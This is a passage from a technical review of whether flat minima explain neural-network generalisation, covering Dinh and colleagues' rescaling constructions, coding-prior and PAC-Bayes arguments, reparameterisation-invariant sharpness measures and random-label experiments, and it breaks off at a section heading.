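For a network with one hidden layer, Dinh and colleagues prove that the low-loss region around every minimum has infinite volume, provided that the loss is continuous and neither weight matrix is zero. They take a small box of low-loss weights around the minimum and rescale it by multiplying the first layer's weights by c and dividing the second layer's by c. This multiplies the box's volume by c to the power n₁ − n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of weights in the two layers. If n₁ and n₂ differ, one rescaled box can be as large as we like. If they are equal, every rescaled box has the same volume, but we can choose infinitely many that don't overlap.

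In the two-weight example, the loss is below 0.005 wherever w₁w₂ is between 0.9 and 1.1. The part of this strip from w₁ = 1 to w₁ = 10 has an area of 0.46, and so does the part from 10 to 100. Each further tenfold increase in w₁ adds the same area, so the strip's total area is infinite. If flatness is measured by this area, all minima are infinitely flat and the measure cannot rank them.

The theorem is a bigger problem for Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition of a flat minimum than for their algorithm, because the algorithm measures a finite box inside the region. In the two-weight example, rescaling lengthens the box in one direction and narrows it in the other, leaving its area unchanged. When the layers differ in size, though, rescaling changes the box's description length by (n₂ − n₁) log c. Enlarging the bigger layer's weights therefore seems to save information, until those weights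 leave the range of the uniform prior that the method implies.

The next theorem also assumes one hidden layer, and a minimum where the Hessian is not zero. For any number M, some rescaling then makes the Hessian's largest eigenvalue at least M. This is because a non-zero Hessian at a minimum has a positive diagonal entry, and the largest eigenvalue is never smaller than any diagonal entry. A rescaling that divides the weights in that entry's layer by 10 multiplies the entry by 100. The trace can also be made as large as we like. So if one minimum generalises better than another, it can be rescaled to be the sharper of the two and still generalise just as well.

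*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) extends the result on the trace beyond ReLU networks. The result holds for any continuous family of changes that stretches some combinations of weights, shrinks others and leaves the loss on every example the same, as long as the Hessian is not zero along the stretched and shrunk directions.

Dinh and colleagues show that rescaling can raise many eigenvalues of the Hessian at once. This matters because a minimum with only a few large eigenvalues could still be flat in most other directions. If the Hessian at a minimum has r non-zero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has n weights, then for any M, some rescaling makes at least r − n eigenvalues larger than M. The rescaling divides every layer except the smallest by the same factor and enlarges the smallest layer to compensate. For an MNIST network whose layers have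 470,400, 360,000 and 6,000 weights, and a Hessian with 100,000 non-zero eigenvalues, rescaling can make at least 94,000 of them arbitrarily large. The theorem gives no guarantee when r is no larger than n, as in the two-weight example, and offsets can reduce the number of eigenvalues that rescaling can raise.

However, rescaling cannot make a minimum arbitrarily flat. If the two layers contribute A and B to the trace, the trace after rescaling is A/c² + Bc², which is never below 2√(AB). In the two-weight example, the lowest trace is 2, at (1, 1). *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) makes the same point about networks that fit their data exactly. Layer rescaling alone may therefore explain a high trace, but not a low one.

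Dinh and colleagues also consider the worst loss in a ball, again using one hidden layer and requiring only that the network's function is not constant. They shrink the first layer until its norm equals the radius of the ball. The ball then contains a point where the first layer is zero and the network gives the same output for every input, so the worst loss in the ball is at least that of the best constant prediction. For ten equally common classes, this is 2.303 nats per image. In the two-weight example, the worst loss within distance 0.1 is 0.011 at (1, 1) and about 0.5 at (10, 0.1). Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar construction for a variant that searches only a random subspace of directions.

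### Changing the coordinates

Layer rescaling moves a network to another point on the same loss surface. Dinh and colleagues' last construction instead keeps the network where it is and changes the coordinates that describe its weights. Let w = g(v), where g is smooth and invertible, and let G be the matrix of derivatives of g. At a minimum, the Hessian in the new coordinates is

GᵀHG

(Away from a minimum, the formula for the new curvature has another term, which contains the gradient.) If a weight w has curvature 100 and we set w = v/10, the curvature with respect to v is 1. The function g can also change the coordinates only inside a small ball around one minimum. With several such changes, we can put any finite set of minima in any order of sharpness without changing the networks' predictions.

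Weight normalisation, a commonly used change of coordinates, replaces a weight vector with a length s and a direction v/|v|. Multiplying v by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged and divides the curvature with respect to v by 100. In these coordinates even the non-zero eigenvalues can be made arbitrarily small, so a minimum can also be flat only because of scaling. The random-subspace variant fails here too, because increasing |v| can make it arbitrarily low.

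Dinh and colleagues considered measuring the network's sensitivity to its inputs instead, but this likewise depends on how we scale the inputs. They conclude that flatness has no bearing on generalisation until we specify and justify the coordinates.

### What happens to the information

Dinh and colleagues trace the contradiction to the original coding arguments, which rely on KL divergence. A change of coordinates leaves KL divergence the same but changes flatness. If we apply the same invertible map to both the weight distribution Q and the coding prior P, their densities change by the same factor at every point, so the ratio Q/P stays the same. If we transform the weights but keep the prior fixed, the KL divergence can change.

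The table compares the two minima of the two-weight example, using β = 0.01 and, for the Gaussian cases, a prior variance of 1 at (1, 1). Information is in nats, and the rows for multiplicative noise leave out the constant C.

| Quantity | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Information, multiplicative noise | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Bound on it from norm and trace | 4.61 | 12.43 |
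| Information, Gaussian noise, fixed Gaussian prior | 3.15 | 54.11 |
| Information, Gaussian noise and prior rescaled together | 3.15 | 3.15 |

With multiplicative noise, the information depends on wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ, which equals w₁²w₂² = 1 for both weights at every minimum, so each weight always tolerates about 10% noise. Achille and Soatto's bound, which uses the norm and the trace, still rises by 7.8 nats. The bound is exact at (1, 1) and becomes looser as the two weights become more unequal.

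Rescaling leaves the divergence unchanged here because the prior 1/|w| has no preferred scale. But this prior is improper, and once we cut it off, the invariance fails at the cut-off. With the cut-off at 10 from an earlier example, half of the noisy values around a weight of 10 would fall outside the prior's range, and the divergence would be infinite.

With the fixed Gaussian prior, the information rises by 51 nats. Only about 2 nats come from the fiftyfold increase in curvature, and the other 49 come from the position term, since (10, 0.1) is much further from zero.

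*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar two-weight example with a ReLU, in which the divergence from a fixed Gaussian prior grows roughly as the square of the rescaling factor.

The log determinant behaves differently from both the trace and the largest eigenvalue. If H has an inverse, rescaling by c changes ½ log det H by

(n₂ − n₁) log c

so the determinant stays the same only when the two layers are the same size. With 1,000 weights in the first layer, 100 in the second and c = 10, the value falls by 2,072 nats. Meanwhile, the curvatures within the second layer rise a hundredfold. The minimum can thus become much sharper in its steepest direction and flatter by volume at the same time.

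However, H has no inverse at an exact minimum of a ReLU network, because the loss is constant along the curve of rescaled networks and at least one eigenvalue is therefore zero. The shift holds exactly for invertible approximations of H, such as its diagonal when all the entries are positive. With a finite prior variance, each direction contributes at least zero nats, so the saving eventually stops and the growing position term outweighs it.

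Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, measured the effect on a real network. They study a Bayesian method that fits a Gaussian around the trained weights and scores the model by its log evidence, which is −(training loss) − |w|²/2λ² − ½ Σ log(1 + λ²hᵢ). Substituting the best Gaussian noise into the objective C(Q) at β = 1 gives the same expression with the opposite sign, so the log evidence is the negative of the total description length.

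Pal and Rai trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They then made 20 versions of the network, rescaling each hidden unit by its own random factor, typically between about 1/2.7 and 2.7. The versions gave the same outputs up to rounding error, but their description lengths differed by up to 34,700 nats, even though Pal and Rai refitted the prior variance for each one.

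They also prove that the evidence doesn't change if the prior transforms in the same way as the curvature. Placing the prior on a reference version of each function achieved this, and reduced the spread across rescalings to below 0.02 nats. But the description length of the same function still depended on the reference, ranging from 47,000 to 59,400 nats across five choices.

Rouchouse and colleagues show that a PAC-Bayes bound still holds if we compute the divergence for whichever rescaling of Q and P makes it lowest, even though P must normally be fixed before seeing the data. This works because rescaling Q does not change the distribution of functions it produces. Their proof uses a representation of the network that is the same for all rescaled versions, such as the products of weights along each path from input to output, together with the signs of the weights. The divergence between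 the distributions that Q and P give over this representation yields a valid bound, and it is never higher than the divergence between the weight distributions, however we rescale them.

For fully connected networks on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, searching for the best rescaling typically reduced the divergence to about a quarter and halved the bound. Some bounds that had been above 100% became informative.

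### What the constructions refute

The constructions show that sharp minima can generalise well, because every well-performing ReLU network has sharp equivalents. They also show that raw sharpness does not reliably rank networks by test error, since we can reverse two networks' ranking by sharpness without changing either function. They are consistent with the claim that low information helps, because a high PAC-Bayes bound does not imply a high test error. The network at (10, 0.1) has a worse bound under the fixed prior, but we can rescale its noisy-weight distribution back to (1, 1) and use the better bound.

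The constructions also do not rule out a correlation between flatness and test error among the minima that training finds. Dinh and colleagues accept that earlier experiments found such a correlation.

Like sharpness, information under a fixed prior is unreliable for ranking networks because rescaling the weights can reverse the order. Pal and Rai compared two CIFAR-10 networks, one with hidden layers of 64 units and one with hidden layers of 128. On the reference versions, the evidence favoured the narrower network by 12,400 nats. After strong random rescaling of the narrower network and mild rescaling of the wider one, the evidence favoured the wider network in all 400 comparisons.

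In reply to Dinh and colleagues, Achille and Soatto say their result is only that flatness implies low information, not the converse, so a sharp minimum that generalises well does not contradict it. The two-weight example supports this, because the information with multiplicative noise is 4.61 nats at both the sharp and the flat minimum.

The reply shows that the theory is consistent, but it gives little support to flatness as an explanation of test error. If both flat and sharp minima can have low information, we can't infer anything about test error from finding a sharp one. Even the implication that Achille and Soatto keep, from flatness to low information, requires a small norm as well as a low trace. Suppose we record the input of the two-weight network in larger units, so that x = 0.01. The network then fits its example at (10, 10) with a trace of 0.02, a hundredth of the trace at (1,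 1) in the original units, but the information with multiplicative noise is still 4.61 nats.

Low information also does not necessarily imply low test error. Achille and Soatto note that their measure is invariant to reparameterisation only if it includes the constant C, but C is infinite under their improper prior, so the measure gives no guarantee on test error. A proper Gaussian prior can give a guarantee, but then the information depends on the scaling of the layers.

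In their later paper, Achille and colleagues suggest that flatness or stability alone may not be enough to explain generalisation, and describe Dinh and colleagues' minima as sharp but not necessarily stable. Achille and colleagues' approximation for mutual information is a stronger answer to Dinh and colleagues, because rescaling the weights in the same way for every dataset doesn't change it. The approximation depends on the product JᵀFJ, where F measures curvature and J describes how far the trained weights move when the data change. A weight that shrinks tenfold has a hundred times the curvature but moves only a tenth as far, so the product stays the same. More generally, no fixed invertible change of the weights can alter their mutual information with the data.

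But this protection depends on the rescaling being fixed in advance. Someone could choose the factor for each hidden unit so that it encodes part of the training data. The network would compute the same function, but its weights would hold more information about the dataset.

One response is to define flatness so that it stays the same under these changes, as *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) does. However, *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) cautions that this invariance is necessary but not sufficient for a link between flatness and test error.

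### Whether training reaches such points

Dinh and colleagues constructed their sharp minima by hand. Raw sharpness might still be useful in practice if training never ended at such points. *Rényi Sharpness* assumes that training may converge to any of the equivalent versions of a network, but the two-weight example suggests that some are much more likely than others.

With very small steps, gradient descent on this example keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, because both squares change at the same rate. To reach (10, 0.1), where the difference is 99.99, training would have to start from weights with the same difference. If both weights start between −1 and 1, the difference is at most 1 in size, and the top eigenvalue at the minimum is at most √5, or about 2.24, which is close to the lowest possible value of 2. For the same reason, when a ReLU network is trained without weight decay, the difference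 between the sums of squared incoming and outgoing weights stays constant for each hidden unit.

Larger steps and weight decay also make training less likely to end at very sharp versions. Gradient descent moves away from a minimum if the step size is more than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. This limit is about 0.02 at (10, 0.1) and 1 at (1, 1). Weight decay penalises w₁² + w₂², which is lowest at (1, 1) among these minima.

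Pal and Rai found that training left some networks close to balanced but not others. They tested the last layer of three ResNets, which are deep networks with connections that skip layers, on the CIFAR-100 image collection. Balancing the incoming and outgoing weights changed the evidence by at most 21 nats, while random rescaling made it worse by 17,000 to 25,000 nats on average, so these networks were already close to balanced. A plain convolutional network on CIFAR-10 was not, since balancing it before fitting the Gaussian lowered the test loss of the averaged predictions from 0.877 to 0.734, with almost the same accuracy. Pal and Rai credit normalisation layers with helping to keep the scales of the ResNets stable, and warn that other architectures or training settings may not do so.

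Training with small batches can also move a network towards a sharper version. Xu and colleagues analyse deep linear networks whose labels contain noise that the network cannot fit. In the limit of small steps, they model small-batch training as ending at the minima where the gradient varies least from batch to batch. These minima all have the same sharpness, wherever training started. They are the flattest minima only if the label noise is equally strong in every output and uncorrelated between outputs.

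According to their formula, training selects very sharp minima only when the noise is extremely unequal across outputs. Consider a network with two layers, two inputs and two outputs that has to reproduce its inputs, which are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The lowest possible trace is 8. If the noise variance in one output is 100 times that in the other, training selects a minimum with a trace of 18.7. A ratio of 10,000 gives a trace of 146, and the trace has no upper limit.

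Xu and colleagues found the same tendency in experiments with ReLU networks on MNIST, and with recurrent networks and transformers. Solutions were sharper when the label noise was more unequal. The drift towards sharper minima stopped when they switched to full-batch gradient descent.

Besides scaling, a shift of the softmax layer's weights can change a sharpness measure without changing the function. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) uses such a shift, which leaves every predicted probability the same. It treats how often large shifts occur in ordinary training as a separate empirical question, and argues that even if they are rare, a guarantee cannot rest on a measure that they change.

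## Flatness measures built to survive reparameterisation

Raw sharpness changes under layer rescaling because it measures every change in the weights on the same scale. A step of 0.1 is small for a weight of 10, but it can reduce a weight of 0.1 to zero. Since Dinh and colleagues published their constructions, researchers have tried measuring steps relative to the weights, transforming the definition of length along with the coordinates, and treating all weight settings that compute the same function as a single point. Each approach works for some reparameterisations but not others.

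### A noise level for each layer

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019), in *Normalized Flat Minima*, attribute the problem to the coding prior. Using the Hessian trace as sharpness amounts to assuming that all weights have the same scale, which is a poor prior for a ReLU network. They instead give each layer its own noise variance σ², the same in P and Q, and choose each variance after training from a list fixed in advance.

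With equal noise on every weight, the best balance between the KL divergence and the rise in loss gave a total of |w − w₀| √(β tr(H)). Tsuzuku and colleagues make the same calculation for each layer, with P centred on zero. If |W| is the norm of a layer's weights and T is the layer's share of the Hessian trace, the layer contributes √β |W|√T. The paper omits the half from the half-trace formula, which changes the result only by a constant factor. The sum of |W|√T over all layers is the *matrix-normalised sharpness*.

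Layer rescaling doesn't change matrix-normalised sharpness, because it multiplies one factor of each product |W|√T by c and divides the other by c. In the two-weight network f(x) = w₂w₁x, the first layer has |W| = |w₁| and √T = |w₂|, and the second has the reverse. The measure is therefore 2|w₁w₂|, which equals 2 at every minimum, while the trace is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Changing the units of the input doesn't affect the measure either. With x = 0.01, the minimum at (10, 10) has a trace of 0.02, but its matrix-normalised sharpness is still 2.

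Rescaling individual hidden units does change the measure. For two copies of this network side by side, with all four weights equal to 1, the measure is 4. Changing one copy's weights to (10, 0.1) raises it to 20.2, although the function is the same. Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore give each row and each column of a weight matrix its own noise factor, and the noise for each weight is the product of its row and column factors. The lowest total cost over these factors is the *normalised sharpness*, which is 4 for both versions of the doubled network. Minimising the cost is a convex problem in the logarithms of the factors, so gradient descent can find the minimum.

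Tsuzuku and colleagues do not give every weight its own variance because each choice adds to the code length. In a network with 784 inputs, 600 hidden units and 10 outputs, where each variance or factor can take 16 values, one choice per layer adds 5.5 nats in total, one per row and column adds about 5,500, and one per weight adds about 1.3 million. They make the same objection to Achille and Soatto's multiplicative noise.

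To test the measure, they trained 100 networks for each of four combinations of architecture and dataset, with anywhere from none to all of the training labels randomised. For Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, the correlation with the gap between training and test accuracy was 0.91 for normalised sharpness and 0.71 for the trace. But they standardised the classifier's scores before computing normalised sharpness, and computed the trace from the ordinary cross-entropy. They standardised the scores because multiplying them all by a constant changes the curvature of the cross-entropy without changing any predicted class. Some of the improvement may therefore come from standardising the scores. Separating networks trained on real labels from those trained on random ones is also an easier test than ranking networks that all learned from real labels.

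### Steps in proportion to each weight

Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2021, is a version of the worst loss in a ball. Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, define it as the largest rise in loss over all changes d that satisfy

Σᵢ (dᵢ/wᵢ)² ≤ ρ²

A weight of 10 can thus move a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.1. In the two-weight network with ρ = 0.1, the largest increase in loss is 0.0107 at every minimum. Within an ordinary ball of the same radius, it was about 0.5 at (10, 0.1).

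Rescaling layers or hidden units doesn't change the measure, as long as the rescaling preserves the function. The softmax shift, which adds the same vector to the weights of every class, also preserves the function but can change the measure because it changes how far each weight may move. Normalised sharpness has this problem too. A weight of exactly zero also cannot move under this definition, however steeply the loss would rise if it did.

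### Relative flatness

Petzka and colleagues (2021) had another reason for scaling curvature by the size of the weights. Let h be the features that a network's last layer receives for one example, and W that layer's weight matrix. Replacing W with W(I + A) gives the same scores as replacing h with h + Ah, so a network that tolerates this relative change in its weights also tolerates the corresponding change in its features.

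If the entries of A are independent noise with variance σ², the expected rise in the loss on this example is about ½σ²κ, where

κ = |h|² tr(WᵀPW), with P = diag(p) − ppᵀ

and p is the vector of predicted probabilities (P here is a matrix, not the coding prior). *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* gives this κ as the relative flatness of the last layer, although a higher value means a sharper minimum.

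According to Da Silva and colleagues, Petzka and colleagues connect relative flatness to test error by splitting the generalisation gap into two terms. One is for how representative the training data are, and the other is for how robust the loss is to changes in the features. Relative flatness concerns only the robustness term, so it can limit the gap only if the training data represent their source well. This condition matters with random labels, because a new image can have almost the same features as a training image but a different label, and a loss that is stable around the training image then does not help.

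Layer rescaling leaves κ unchanged. For the two-weight network with squared-error loss, κ is w₁²w₂², which is 1 at every minimum. Rescaling a single neuron that supplies the last layer's features can change the last-layer formula's value, although Da Silva and colleagues describe the measure as invariant to single-neuron rescaling too. Suppose there are two features, both equal to 1, whose outgoing weights each contribute 1 to tr(WᵀPW). Then κ is 2 × 2 = 4. Multiplying one feature by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 raises κ to 101 × 1.01, or about 102.

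The softmax shift doesn't change κ, but it changes the upper bound that recent studies have used in place of κ, |W|²|h|²(1 − |p|²). For two classes with weights 1 and −1 and a feature of 1, both quantities are 0.42. Adding 10 to both weights leaves κ at 0.42 and raises the bound to 42.4. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* fixes the bound by subtracting the average class vector from every row of W, which gives the lowest value any shift can reach.

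For five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, the uncorrected bound started only 10% to 12% above the corrected one, and weight decay narrowed the difference. But setting one class's weights to zero, a standard convention in statistics, doubles the bound on average. In small transformers trained on modular addition, even the corrected bound was over 100 times κ, so a low κ does not guarantee a low bound.

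### Transforming the metric with the coordinates

Scaling sharpness by weight size does not make it invariant to every change of coordinates. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, attribute the remaining inconsistency to an unstated definition of length. Such a definition is called a metric, and it is a matrix M that gives a small step d the squared length dᵀMd. Ordinary sharpness uses the identity matrix as M in whatever coordinates we use.

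A change of coordinates with derivative matrix G turns the Hessian at a minimum into GᵀHG. It should likewise turn the metric into GᵀMG, but the usual calculation resets the metric to the identity. If we transform both, then M⁻¹H becomes

G⁻¹(M⁻¹H)G

which has the same eigenvalues, trace and determinant as before. In the earlier example with w = v/10, the curvature falls from 100 to 1. A step of length 1 in v now has a squared length of 0.01, so the ratio is still 100.

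This works for every metric, so it does not help us choose one. It also does not solve the problem of layer rescaling, because (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are different points in the same coordinates. Their traces still differ if the metric is the identity at both. Kristiadi and colleagues leave such symmetries to future work and say they are not proposing a better predictor of generalisation.

For the trace of M⁻¹H to stay the same under layer rescaling, the metric M has to vary with the weights in a way that offsets the change in the Hessian H. The diagonal matrix with entries 1/wᵢ² does this. The trace is then Σ wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ, which equals 2 at every minimum of the two-weight network. Achille and Soatto's formula for multiplicative noise contains the same products wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ but sums their logarithms.

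### The Fisher matrix as the metric

The Fisher information matrix F is an obvious candidate for M because it depends on the network's predictions and transforms correctly under a change of coordinates. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, credit Jang and colleagues (2022) with a Fisher-based measure that is invariant to coordinate changes and to rescaling in ReLU networks. Their own measure, Riemannian sharpness, is tr(F⁻¹H).

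Their proof of invariance requires F to have an inverse, which it lacks in large networks. Kristiadi and colleagues give this as a reason not to treat F as a metric on the weights of such networks. We could restrict the calculation to the directions in which F is not zero, but this causes a worse problem. When a network fits its data exactly under a squared-error loss, H equals F, so F⁻¹H is the identity on those directions and its trace is the number of such directions. That number is 1 at every minimum of the two-weight network, so the measure is invariant but no longer depends on how steep the loss is. With cross-entropy, the trace differs from that number only to the extent that H and F differ.

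In practice, Ahmed and colleagues keep only the diagonals of F and H and add a small constant, called damping, to each diagonal entry of F to avoid dividing by zero. They acknowledge that this estimate is only approximately invariant and attribute this to the diagonal approximation. For layer rescaling, damping is the more likely cause, because rescaling multiplies corresponding diagonal entries of F and H by the same factor, which leaves their ratio unchanged. For the two-weight network, the estimate without damping is 2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), while damping of 0.01 changes it to 1.98 at (1, 1) and 1.50 at (10, 0.1).

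They tested the estimate on small networks trained with different batch sizes:

| Dataset | Batch size | Riemannian sharpness | Hessian trace | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 32 | 388 | 0.8 | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 128 | 12,285 | 24.6 | 98.1% |
| MNIST | 512 | 71,656 | 143.7 | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 128,412 | 299.0 | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 386,247 | 825.7 | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 802,797 | 1,658.8 | 76.6% |

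On MNIST, networks with lower sharpness had higher accuracy, but the ordinary trace ranked them the same way. Riemannian sharpness was roughly 500 times the trace in all three MNIST rows and 429 to 484 times the trace on CIFAR-10, so it added very little information beyond the trace. Damping much larger than most entries of F would produce such a steady ratio. On CIFAR-10, the most accurate networks had neither the lowest nor the highest sharpness. When Ahmed and colleagues varied the learning rate instead, the lowest sharpness coincided with the worst accuracy, 60.9%, which they attribute to unstable training.

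They also present a PAC-Bayes bound as proof that flatness in this sense improves generalisation. However, sharpness is in the denominator of the printed formula, so the bound falls as sharpness rises. The denominator also contains the smallest eigenvalue of F, which is zero for large networks, so the bound would be infinite.

### Treating equivalent networks as one

Another approach treats all weight vectors related by a symmetry as a single point and measures flatness in the resulting quotient space. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) applies this idea to networks with one hidden layer, and attributes some of the flatness of their loss surfaces to the freedom to rescale hidden units rather than to the function the network computes.

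Pittorino and colleagues (2022) removed symmetries to study the flat regions of the loss surface. A simple way to remove a symmetry is to pick one representative for each function, but the sharpness then depends on which representative is picked. If the two-weight network has to multiply its input by 4, requiring the first weight to be 1 gives (1, 4) and a trace of 17, while requiring the weights to be equal gives (2, 2) and a trace of 8. Pal and Rai found a similar dependence when they placed their prior on reference versions of a network.

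Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have many more symmetries than ReLU networks. Their attention layers compare words or image patches using two weight matrices, U and V, and the result depends only on the product UVᵀ. For any invertible matrix R, replacing U with UR⁻¹ and V with VRᵀ leaves this product unchanged. The same is true of a second pair of matrices in the layer. Da Silva and colleagues calculate that a single attention layer of width d has 4d² weights and that these symmetries make 2d² of them redundant. By comparison, a ReLU network with 784 inputs, 600 hidden units and 10 outputs has 600 redundant directions among 476,400 weights.

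Adaptive sharpness corrects only for rescaling, which is the case where R is diagonal. Suppose U and V are both the single row (1, 0) and the loss is ½(UVᵀ − 1)². For small ρ, the adaptive sharpness is about ρ². Rotating both rows by 45 degrees turns them into (0.71, 0.71). The product UVᵀ is still 1, but the sharpness falls to about ½ρ².

To correct for every R, da Silva and colleagues define *geodesic sharpness* as follows:

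1. Choose a metric that gives a step the same length at every equivalent setting of the weights.
2. Consider only steps that are perpendicular, under this metric, to the directions in which the function stays the same.
3. From the trained weights, follow the curved equivalent of a straight line (a geodesic) in each such direction, with an initial velocity of length at most ρ.
4. Take the largest rise in loss at the end of these paths.

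The method has no exact formula for the geodesics in attention layers, so it uses a straight step plus a quadratic correction. It keeps adaptive sharpness for the other layers. The Fisher matrix would not work as the metric in the first step without changes, because it gives zero length to steps along the symmetries. *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* handles this by using Euclidean length to decide which directions are perpendicular to the symmetries.

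Da Silva and colleagues tested two metrics. One measures changes in each matrix relative to the matrix itself, and the other weights changes in each matrix by the size of its partner. They used Kendall's τ to compare the resulting measures with the generalisation gap. Kendall's τ is the share of network pairs that two quantities rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

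| Networks | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic, relative metric | Geodesic, partner metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 simple linear networks, synthetic data | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
| 72 image classifiers, ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| 35 language models (BERT), sentence-pair task | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

Geodesic sharpness had the stronger correlation with the generalisation gap in every comparison, which suggests that the extra symmetries had been obscuring a relationship between sharpness and generalisation. But flat minima can explain good generalisation only if that correlation is positive, and on ImageNet the sharper network of a pair had the smaller gap about 85% of the time. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has limited use as a predictor until someone can explain why the sign of the correlation changes between tasks.

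### Invariance does not pick a measure

Invariance rules out measures that change when the function does not, but infinitely many measures remain, and they can disagree. Consider a network with two hidden units, each with its own input, that computes u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂. Its only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and a target of 1. Network A computes x₁ and network B computes ½x₁ + ¼x₂, so both fit the example exactly. Rescaling the hidden units changes none of the following measures:

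| Measure | A | B | Flatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace scaled by squared weights, Σ wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ | 2 | 1 | B |
| Normalised sharpness | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| Lowest trace that any rescaling can reach | 2 | 3 | A |

Network A makes no errors on new data if the true rule is x₁, and network B makes none if the true rule is ½x₁ + ¼x₂. The training set is the same either way, so a measure calculated from the training data and the weights can't rank the two networks correctly in both cases. Such a measure can predict test error only if the functions that score as flat suit the problem, and invariance doesn't guarantee that.

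Da Silva and colleagues accept that symmetry does not determine the metric. They regard the choice as a technical one, similar to rescaling the variables before running an optimiser, and report that their two metrics gave similar results on the networks they tested. However, the two metrics can also give very different results. In the two-weight network with ρ = 0.1 and a target of 1, the geodesic sharpness is 0.0115 under the relative metric and 0.0100 under the other. With a target of 10, it is 1.15 under the relative metric and still 0.0100 under the other.

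Ahmed and colleagues cite a theorem by Čencov, which shows that the Fisher matrix is the only metric on probability distributions that stays the same when we summarise data without losing relevant information. This is a good argument for using the Fisher matrix to compare predictions. But the theorem is not about test error, and the Fisher-based trace gives no information about flatness for networks that fit their data exactly under a squared-error loss.

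Deriving the measure from a result about generalisation seems more promising. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* does this for solutions that fit the training data exactly. It proves that if small-batch training is stable near such a solution, the solution is flat in the quotient space. It also proves that this flatness limits how sharply the function varies with its inputs, which in turn limits the generalisation gap.

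Normalised sharpness is invariant, and Tsuzuku and colleagues derive it from a PAC-Bayes bound, which gives a reason to expect it to predict test error. However, the bound applies to a noisy network, and they assume that noise that barely affects the training loss will also barely affect the test error. The derivation also depends on centring the prior on zero. They saw no benefit from centring it on the initial weights in deep networks, whereas Dziugaite and Roy obtained much better bounds that way. A different centre would give a different measure, so choosing a flatness measure again amounts to choosing a coding prior.

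## Measuring the information held by trained networks

Measuring the information in a trained network requires choosing a coding prior, a noise distribution and a value of β. Nobody can do the resulting calculation exactly over millions of weights, so researchers have tried several approximations. Random labels are a good first test of these approximations because we know how much information the labels contain.

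### The cost of memorising random labels

Achille and Soatto trained networks with multiplicative noise on the weights, minimising the training loss plus β times the information in the weights. With an ideal code, memorising random labels lowers this sum only if β is below 1. They tested this on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. A small version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, fitted the labels at low β and stopped fitting them near β = 1, for training sets of various sizes. They then trained three architectures on 10,000 images, with β between 0.01 and 100. All three switched sharply from fitting the random labels to not fitting them at a β somewhat below 1. With true labels, a wide range of β above 1 let the network fit the data without much overfitting.

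In a second experiment, they fixed β at 0.1, took 30,000 images and replaced a growing share of the true labels with random ones. Fully random labels raised the information in the weights by about 3 nats per image. With multiplicative noise, the information is known only up to the unknown constant C, so the total for any one network can't be determined. The increase can be, because C is the same for every run of the same network and cancels out.

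Storing 3 nats in the weights per memorised label may also explain why memorisation stopped at a β below 1. Fitting a label lowers the loss by up to 2.303 nats, so storing 3 nats to fit it can reduce the training objective only if β is below 2.303/3, or about 0.77. This comparison is rough because the information stored per label near the threshold may differ from the amount at β = 0.1.

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, ran a similar test on MNIST at β = 1, with additive Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior. With true labels, about half of the total description length was information in the weights. With random labels, training removed all information from the weights, and the total length was the same as without a network. This result describes the noisy network with the shortest description, which doesn't fit the random labels, so it doesn't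 support their inference that networks which fit random labels have learned nothing. The weights of an ordinary network that has memorised its labels are different and can hold a lot of information, as in Dziugaite and Roy's random-label network.

### Test error and irrelevant detail

Achille and Soatto also compared two ways of making a network more complex. They trained All-CNN, a network made almost entirely of convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10 with true labels. When they added more filters to every layer, the test error levelled off instead of rising. When they kept the size fixed and varied β, the test error followed a U-shaped curve, high when the weights held very little or very much information and lowest in between. This suggests that the information in the weights is a better measure of a network's complexity than their number.

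However, lowering β also reduces the noise during training, and noise can improve test error in ways other than limiting information. The experiment also covers only one architecture and one dataset. It does not show whether information predicts test error among networks trained in the ordinary way.

Their theory also predicts that limiting the information in the weights makes the activations less sensitive to irrelevant detail. To test this, they covered parts of MNIST digits with ten small squares at random positions and trained classifiers at several values of β. They then trained a second network to predict whether a set of activations and a pattern of squares came from the same image, and used its confidence to estimate the mutual information between the two. As β rose, the activations held less information about the squares but the same amount about the digit.

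A weak second network could give the same result by missing information that is present, and Achille and Soatto say that their estimate comes with no guarantee. They also trained a generator to reconstruct photographs of faces from the classifier's activations, with a similar result. At higher β, the reconstructions kept the person's expression and hair colour, but the background and hairstyle became increasingly random.

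### Gaussian and Shannon values compared

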